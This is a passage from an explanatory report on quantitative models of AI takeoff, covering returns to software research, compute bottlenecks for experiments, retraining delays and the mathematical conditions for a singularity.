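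In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste were improving. If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings, a thousandfold rise, take six and a half months in the old forecast and more than four years in the new one. The estimate is very uncertain. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they get faster at least as quickly as in the old forecast.

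The difference comes mainly from how quickly AI's taste, its skill at choosing experiments, improves. The forecasters estimated this from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. That is better than assigning the speed-up directly, but taste may not improve at the same rate as the skills people have measured.

Growing computing power and better coding also speed up takeoff, so the new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Lifland's version gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered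 more than the exact inputs.

### How the forecasts have compared with events

The forecasters attributed the five-year shift more to better modelling than to new evidence of slow progress. They reported that one measure, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time, had grown more slowly than they expected, which moved their forecast for the superhuman coder back by about 0.6 years. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the version that requires success only half the time. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo still expected much the same sequence of events as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later.

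Davidson's simulations gave a median date of 2043 for full automation of cognitive work. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives earlier dates, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. With its median inputs, GATE gives 2034.

These comparisons test forecasts of progress up to human-level AI, not of the takeoff after it. As of October 2026, the date originally forecast for the superhuman coder is still five months away, so the forecast speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 can't yet be checked against results.

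### What counts as better thinking

The models represent the classic mechanisms in different ways:

| Model | Self-improvement | Software gains | Higher quality of thought | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | equations for AI research labour | equation | a parameter up to human level, then absent | absent |
| GATE | equations, but only through investment | equation with a ceiling | a parameter up to human level, then absent | absent |
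| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | a speed-up parameter for each milestone | hidden in the estimates of human research time | parameters based on differences between researchers | absent |
| AI Futures Model | equations for coding and research taste | equation | equation for research taste | absent |

In Davidson's model and GATE, better AI can do more kinds of tasks until it can do them all. After that, more effective compute acts like a larger workforce. Neither model represents ideas that human-level researchers would never have, however many of them there were. The AI Futures Model comes closest to representing better thinking, but it includes only one part of it, research taste, and converts research ability into general ability very roughly.

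None of the four models has a term for molecular manufacturing. GATE limits total computing power by the heat that the Earth can safely release, assuming the best possible efficiency for the present type of chip. The radically more efficient computers that Drexler and Yudkowsky imagined would raise that limit.

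## Whether software progress alone can sustain itself

In Davidson's simulation and the AI 2027 forecast, better software drives the last and fastest part of the takeoff. A takeoff within months would be over before new chip factories could be built, so it depends largely on whether better algorithms can lead to still better ones, faster and faster, on the same chips.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility, called a software intelligence explosion, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Their definition of software includes network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. They expected that a company whose AI could do all its research would soon have far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up sharply at first. After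 that, better AI would do more research, but improvements would be harder to find because researchers would already have found the easiest ones.

### The threshold

Jones's research equation can represent both forces:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. Jones's researchers were people, so better technology did not directly add to their number. When AI does all the research, the labour comes from chips. If C is the fixed stock of computing power, then in suitable units

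L = C·A

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is dA/dt = k·A^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Solomonoff and Moravec had taken the same step for hardware. With a fixed number of human researchers, p was 1 − β, so automation adds λ to the exponent. Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

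The equation also determines how quickly the pace changes. Each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 0.6 as an illustration and assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.09 | 15 months | 51 months |
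| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.26 | 0.92 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 1.89 | 0.82 | 4.8 months | 5.5 months |

Even with r at 0.83, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in little more than a year. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out very fast progress, at least for a while, if the first doubling comes quickly enough. The value of r matters more the longer the process continues. A thousandfold gain takes three times as long in the top row as in the bottom one, and a millionfold gain takes nine times as long.

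A lower λ would bring all these ratios closer to 1, because the extra researchers would duplicate more of one another's work. If λ were 0.3, for example, each doubling with r = 1.89 would take 0.91 times as long as the last. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how strongly it accelerates also depends on λ.

### Estimates of r

As with chips, researchers can estimate r by comparing the growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers in a field and looked at software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

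Past software research is arguably the closest available guide to the research that would drive an AI takeoff, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out. But estimates of the returns to research differ by field. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares methods of estimating these returns, from simple calculations to Bayesian inference, and its estimate for computer chess is below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers and gets central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

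Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a wide range for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starting from past data and adjusting for the computing power that experiments need and for AI becoming smarter over time. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these results with a new estimate.

| Source | Basis | r | Range |
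|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision, with papers as the measure of effort | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models, with papers as the measure of effort | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | software progress in several fields, compared with growth in researchers | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
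| Tadepalli | cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance, compared with staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges mean different things. Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, while Davidson and Houlden's range covers every value they allowed in their simulation. Tadepalli calculated the chess interval from a published standard error of 0.15. Of the single-field intervals, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1.

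That result depends heavily on how one measures research effort. A count of papers on language models omits ideas from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network, and much of the inspiration for these came from computer vision. The count also omits the many people who train models without publishing.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing spending about 3.7-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. In natural logarithms, research effort grew by 1.15 a year and efficiency by 1.1, and dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an r of about 0.96.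 Estimates of r for the same field can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the measure.

OpenAI also benefited from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Counting that research would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r. But academic ideas may contribute less to the largest models, because many might not work at that scale.

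The data on software progress are also poor. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Models that reason at length before answering may have sped up progress, which an average would not show.

Better data would not remove all the uncertainty, because Jones's equation describes economies in which research and technology grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so it implies that infinitely many would make infinite progress instantly, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the present quality of software limits what extra researchers can add, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

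The estimates from past data also come from a period when researchers had increasing computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's simple correction for a fixed supply of chips cuts r to a third of its measured value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

Ho and Whitfill argue that we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of the same records. Among other things, they propose finding out how much software progress has come from better data. If most of it has, an explosion becomes less likely, presumably because a company can't produce all the data it needs just by thinking harder about algorithms.

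### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after a company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would then be 900 times as large. They assumed that software progress would initially speed up by a much smaller factor, between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

Part of the evidence for this comes from a survey of five AI researchers, who expected such a workforce to make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing power have each produced about half of recent progress. With computing power fixed, software would therefore have to improve ten times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. When asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments,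 the researchers gave answers that implied a factor of 28 for software instead of 10, which shows how uncertain such estimates are.

The simulation also needs a ceiling on software efficiency, which would otherwise become infinite if r stayed above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimated that AI training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They then added possible gains beyond that, such as better data and learning algorithms, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

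In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling, which shortens the acceleration considerably. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1, and progress stops accelerating, after only a sixth of the doublings. A ceiling ten orders of magnitude away allows about 33 doublings, so progress accelerates for only the first five or six, then continues for much longer at a declining pace. If r starts at 3, the acceleration lasts for two thirds of the doublings.

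The simulations gave these approximate chances:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| at least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

For comparison, about three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. "Progress" here includes the usual contribution from more chips, so fitting three years of it into one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

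Self-sustaining acceleration matters most for the shorter, more extreme scenarios. If the initial speed-up stayed constant, three years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of six. Davidson and Houlden's assumptions give a 60% chance of at least that, the same as the simulation gives with acceleration. Three years of progress in four months would require a constant speed-up of 18. The chance of at least that is only 21%, about half of what the simulation gives.

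The chance that progress accelerates at all, also about 60%, comes almost directly from the range chosen for r. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts 58% of it above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

They concluded that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, and might be more than ten times. They did not expect a 30-fold speedup without a radically new approach to AI. Their model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median AI 2027 forecast. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, by contrast, doubted that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms.

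Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The model assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out both a breakthrough that opens up new kinds of progress and a sudden end to progress in the current approach.

### When AI can do only some of the research

The condition r > 1 applies once AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli instead considers a laboratory in which people must always do some of it, though an ever smaller share. Better technology then increases both the share of research tasks AI can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, and the amount of work it produces per chip on the tasks it can already do, which Tadepalli calls efficiency.

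The model uses the same weak links as the growth models, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. The table shows how much research the laboratory can do, compared with what its human staff could do alone, if it assigns people and chips to tasks as well as possible. The columns show how much AI labour the chips supply.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited |
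|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

Large gains require both more AI labour and AI that can do a larger share of the tasks. If AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from ten times the human staff to an unlimited amount hardly helps, because people can't keep up with their half. Raising AI's share of the tasks from 90% to 99% doesn't help at all if the chips supply AI labour equal to only ten times the human staff, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks and the laboratory never has more than eleven times its original workforce.

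Let A be the general level of AI technology. Tadepalli assumes that

- efficiency grows in proportion to A^η
- the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ)

where η (eta) and μ (mu) determine how strongly technology affects each. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if both of these inequalities hold:

efficiency: λη/β > 1

capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is the earlier requirement that r be above 1. If A simply measures efficiency, η is 1 and the left-hand side is λ/β. The capability condition requires the human share of the work to shrink fast enough that people don't hold back the rest. It is harder to meet when σ is low. In the long run, the smaller of the two left-hand sides determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

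In the growth models, an explosion with σ below 1 requires AI to automate every task. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, but an explosion can still occur if the remaining human share keeps shrinking quickly enough. If AI did automate everything, the capability condition would no longer matter, and the outcome would depend on the efficiency condition.

### Estimating both conditions

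Tadepalli estimates efficiency gains in running AI rather than training it, because running AI supplies the research labour. The main evidence is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Among models that anyone can download, the computation needed for that score fell about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware. Tadepalli gave this figure half the weight and divided the rest equally among three estimates based on training, for a combined rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the combined efficiency rate by the logarithm of the staff growth rate gives 1.07.

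The result depends heavily on the weights. The price data alone would give returns of about 1.4, while one of the training estimates alone would give about 0.1. That estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If future innovations follow this pattern, software may improve much more slowly on a fixed stock of chips than it has while the number of chips was growing.

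To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Based on how research work divides between short and long tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

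This figure is less reliable than it looks. The 60% comes from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear goal and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so an AI that does well on a long programming task may still be unable to choose a promising research question.

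Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs across the published evidence.

| Condition | Baseline returns | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | – | – | 49% |

A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw their inputs from ranges meant to cover the available evidence. He warns that this share is not the probability of such an explosion, because different ranges would give a different share. The data also come from a period when people did most of the research.

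A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. These results come from a model that leaves out computing power for experiments, which could be a tighter limit than either condition.

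### Many researchers or better ones

Like the earlier labour models, the equation for r treats greater efficiency only as more workers. Tadepalli points out that, under Jones's equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

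Adding researchers helps if each has some chance of success. If one researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of making a discovery in a year, a million researchers working independently have a 63% chance. But copies of the same AI system tend to share its blind spots, so their chances are far from independent, and another million copies won't help if none of them can understand the problem.

The objection is strongest before AI can match good human researchers. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts after that point, with AI systems as capable as the people they replace, so it doesn't assume that many weak researchers can do the work of strong ones. It may still miss what happens once AI systems become better than any human researcher, because, like Davidson's earlier simulation, it represents this only as more labour.

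Davidson and Houlden illustrate their results with a speculative estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A millionfold rise in effective compute might allow a thousand times as many AI systems, each thinking four times as fast and with significantly greater ability. A company with 30,000 expert-level systems would then have 30 million superhuman ones. Copies and speed account for only a factor of 4,000, so much of the extra effective compute goes into greater ability, which a simple count of researchers could leave out.

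Tadepalli's division of research into tasks answers part of the objection. More copies can't do a task that is beyond the system's ability, so a crowd of students can't replace Radford on the tasks that only Radford can do. Within each task, however, the model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a much lower cost. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption is least convincing for choosing research directions, where many adequate choices may be worth less than one excellent one. The model therefore excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Model.

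It isn't clear whether including intelligence would make an explosion more or less likely, and Ho and Whitfill give reasons for both. A smarter researcher might be worth far more than several ordinary ones, which would raise the effective value of r. But if research produces intelligence rather than efficiency, its output has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and slower growth from the same effort means a lower r.

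The value of β may also change. All the estimates measure how quickly human researchers run out of good ideas. A new kind of mind might easily find ideas that people had overlooked, which could make progress faster than the human record suggests. This could happen again with each substantially different system, though nobody knows how many such ideas exist. Data on human research can't settle the question, because these systems don't exist yet.

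## Compute for experiments and the time each round takes

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers train trial models to find out what works, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can train. They also have to wait for the results and for the next large model to finish training. Either the limit on chips or the waiting time could hold back a software intelligence explosion, even if r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

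### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added experiments to Jones's research equation:

dA/dt = θ·F(K, L)^λ·A^(1−β)

A is again the efficiency of AI software, and θ sets the pace of improvement. K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour, and F combines the two into a measure of research effort. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, L grows with A while K stays fixed.

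Whether progress then accelerates depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour:

- if σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before
- if σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing power in research, so a weight of two thirds requires an r above 3
- if σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances

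Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

A σ below 1 caps research effort, but the cap can be high. The table assumes that labour and computing power have equal weight and that researchers never duplicate one another's work.

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited AI researchers on the same chips |
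|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson uses a σ of 0.83 to illustrate the economists' objection. At thirty times the old pace, a month of research would at first bring two and a half years of progress. Once research effort neared its ceiling, progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. A σ slightly below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a large burst of progress.

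Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If computing power can easily replace labour, companies should have bought far more computing power per researcher. The estimate uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff, wages, chip rental prices and computing power.

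They analysed these data in two ways. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58. A 10% rise in the price of labour relative to computing power went with a 28% rise in computing power per researcher, so labour and computing power looked like good substitutes.

They also counted "near-frontier" experiments, which are about as large as the models a company is currently training. Chips became cheaper, but the models grew faster than prices fell. If chips become ten times cheaper while models become a hundred times larger, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. On this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

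If σ is 2.58, limited computing power for experiments would not stop an explosion, but if σ is near zero, it would prevent even a large one-time speed-up. Each estimate has a serious weakness. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the trained models should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The high estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently.

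The low estimate relies on a worse assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they set it at one third of the computing power for training, at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

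More data of this kind might not settle the matter, because no past company had millions of researchers sharing one stock of chips. The answer depends on whether useful research requires experiments close to full scale.

### How past progress depended on scale

The history of language models suggests that size matters. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the source of one of Tadepalli's estimates of efficiency progress. They removed the innovations one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and measured how much more computation the network then needed.

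Most of the innovations each saved less than half of the computation. Together, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, they made training only about eight times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 22, so some of the gains overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023 gave even an early style of Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, which also grew with scale. Together, the switch to Transformers and the better balance accounted for 88% of the reconstructed 3,360-fold total, measured on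 a logarithmic scale.

Part of the measured progress therefore came from using an existing idea on more chips. By the same extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, when researchers introduced it. The advantage has since grown without further invention, but it would not have grown on a fixed stock of chips. An estimate of r that includes all of this progress as the result of research effort is too high to use for a software intelligence explosion.

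How fast algorithms appear to improve can depend on the baseline. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, makes a Transformer roughly twice as efficient. If a company trained a series of such models with more computing power each year, its algorithms would appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

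These results are a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on training data and covered innovations only up to 2023, before developers made heavy use of models that reason at length. Even if progress depends on scale, a company with an enormous fixed stock of chips could get the full benefit of a new design at that scale immediately, so further large gains on fixed chips remain possible.

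Such a design may be harder to find than to use, because it can look unremarkable in a small trial. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports a similar pattern in his University of Chicago team's research, where the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and validate.

### Getting more from each experiment

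Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the computation, so it can run twice as many such experiments. This argument holds if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability. If they always need to test ideas on models as advanced as their newest one, the advantage disappears, because the company also uses the better algorithms to make its newest model more advanced.

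Researchers could also rely on smaller experiments. If trials at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this fixed saving speeds up progress without changing the conditions for an explosion. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep improving at predicting large results from small trials. The work on Transformers and LSTMs shows why this is difficult, though an AI that measured how an idea's benefit changed across several small sizes might detect what a single trial would miss.

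Kokotajlo and Lifland emphasise the reply that experiments could be chosen better. But judgement about which experiments to run would also have to keep improving, because a one-time gain raises the pace only once.

### Training each new model from scratch

Training new AI models also takes time during an intelligence explosion. Davidson examined this delay in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At the time, the best models took about three months to train.

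He started from a rough estimate that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, rather than a better one. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, which is a much larger proportional increase.

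This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. Half the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous retraining. After 60 days, each unit of computation spent on training is four times as effective, but the model's total effective training has risen by only 60%, because most of it used the old algorithms.

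The table gives the number of months until efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concluded that the explosion would probably take more than ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter or companies could gain a lot without retraining, for example by building better tools around a model, which can improve it immediately. He also assumed that halving the computation can halve the training time, which requires a company to keep dividing the work efficiently among its chips.

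### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible. A differential equation leaves this time out by treating every small gain as if it helped immediately. Davidson's model can reach a singularity only because retraining gets faster without limit.

Let T_n be the length of round n, and let ΔA_n be the improvement in ability, A, during that round. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

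T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite

and

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite

For total improvement to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds must fit into that time, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite total. The gains from those rounds must also add up to more than any limit.

Suppose the first round takes six months. The table shows how long a given number of rounds takes if the time per round stays fixed, shrinks as 1/n (six months, three, two, one and a half), or halves with each round.

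| Rounds completed | Fixed | Shrinking as 1/n | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 years | 12.5 months | 11.3 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 17.6 months | just under 12 months |
| 100 | 50 years | 31 months | just under 12 months |
| 1,000 | 500 years | 45 months | just under 12 months |

Of the cases considered, only the one in which each round takes half as long as the last allows a singularity. If the first round takes six months, the singularity comes after exactly 12 months, provided the gains add up without limit. In Moravec's borderline case, the time per round shrinks as 1/n, and the total time has no limit. Even then, if each round raises A by 10%, the first hundred rounds make A almost 14,000 times as large in 31 months.

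Growth can be extremely fast even with a fixed generation time. Suppose each round takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million by the end of a year. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but there is no singularity. The differential equation dA/dt = A², with time measured in the same three-month units, would reach infinity after six weeks from the same starting value.

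Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found the same effect of a fixed delay in a version of Jones's equation where better software adds to research labour only after a time D, perhaps because a company has to train and deploy a new model. During any interval of length D, the labour comes from software that existed before the interval began, so both the labour and the progress it produces are finite. With a D of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain becomes a hundredfold gain after 6.4 months and a ten-thousandfold gain after 12.8.

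One of Ord's comparisons shows how little a singularity can matter in practice. In the first process, the generation time shrinks as 1/n, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but round n adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process has a singularity, which comes after about 101 units of time. If A starts at 1 in both, then after about two units it has reached a number with 620 digits in the first process and only about 3 in the second.

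### From faster rounds to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but the gains from that alone should soon run out. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times, but each probably has a minimum length.

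If every round brings the same percentage gain, Ord expects progress to go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more of the work and shortens each round, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

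For example, suppose each round makes AI 50% more capable and takes a year at human speed. With AI's help, each round is 20% shorter than the one before, until rounds reach a minimum of one month. Twelve rounds raise capability about 130-fold. They take 12 years at human speed, a little under five years while rounds are getting shorter, and one year at the minimum length, so progress is fastest after rounds have stopped getting shorter.

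These phases depend on each round bringing the same percentage gain. If rounds become shorter partly because developers attempt smaller improvements, progress may not speed up. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that follows it. These figures would be most informative alongside a measure of how much each round improved the system.

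### How uncertain the date would be

Even if the rounds shortened quickly enough for a singularity, nobody could predict its date precisely. Li and colleagues replace steady progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor and shortens the average wait for the next one by a constant percentage. This resembles Ord's halving case, with waits that vary around their average. Whether a singularity occurs still depends on r being above 1, but the randomness spreads out the possible dates.

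Their calculations start with software improving at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, and use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. Without randomness, the singularity comes after 16.7 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average date, in months | Range containing 90% of dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 |
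| doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 |

If progress comes from a few large improvements, the date depends heavily on luck, because differences in when they arrive don't average out as they would across many small ones. A long wait for the first tenfold improvement, for example, can delay the date by years.

Li and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts. The λ of 1.40 exceeds the usual limit of 1 in Jones's equation, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.76 times, and the singularity would come much later.

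In this model, when each improvement doubles A, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, so forecasts do not become proportionally more accurate as the date approaches. The standard deviation is seven months when an average of 19 months remain, and about three weeks when an average of two months remain. Planning around a fixed date would therefore be risky even for someone who knew the equation exactly.

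Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty matters more than the randomness. Li and colleagues also calculated dates without randomness for a range of values of r, 90% of which lie between about 0.73 and 2.09. About a quarter of all the values are 1 or less and give no singularity. For the rest, the median date is 17 months away, but 15% of the dates are more than five years away and 7% are more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 can delay the singularity almost indefinitely.

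Observers might also recognise the acceleration very late. Li and colleagues imagine someone who sees every improvement and already knows the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be. This person has to decide, with at most a 5% chance of error, whether progress is accelerating or steadily exponential. If each improvement is 1%, the decision takes 130 improvements, or 6.6 months on average, which leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement is a doubling, the decision takes nine improvements and 17.3 months, which leaves an average of 1.7 months.

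## Chips, factories and robots in the models

A software intelligence explosion runs on a fixed stock of chips. If AI could also design better chips and build more of them, researchers would have more computing power for experiments, and this might sustain a software feedback loop that would otherwise die out. But new chips and factories take longer to arrive than new algorithms.

### Three loops and three explosions

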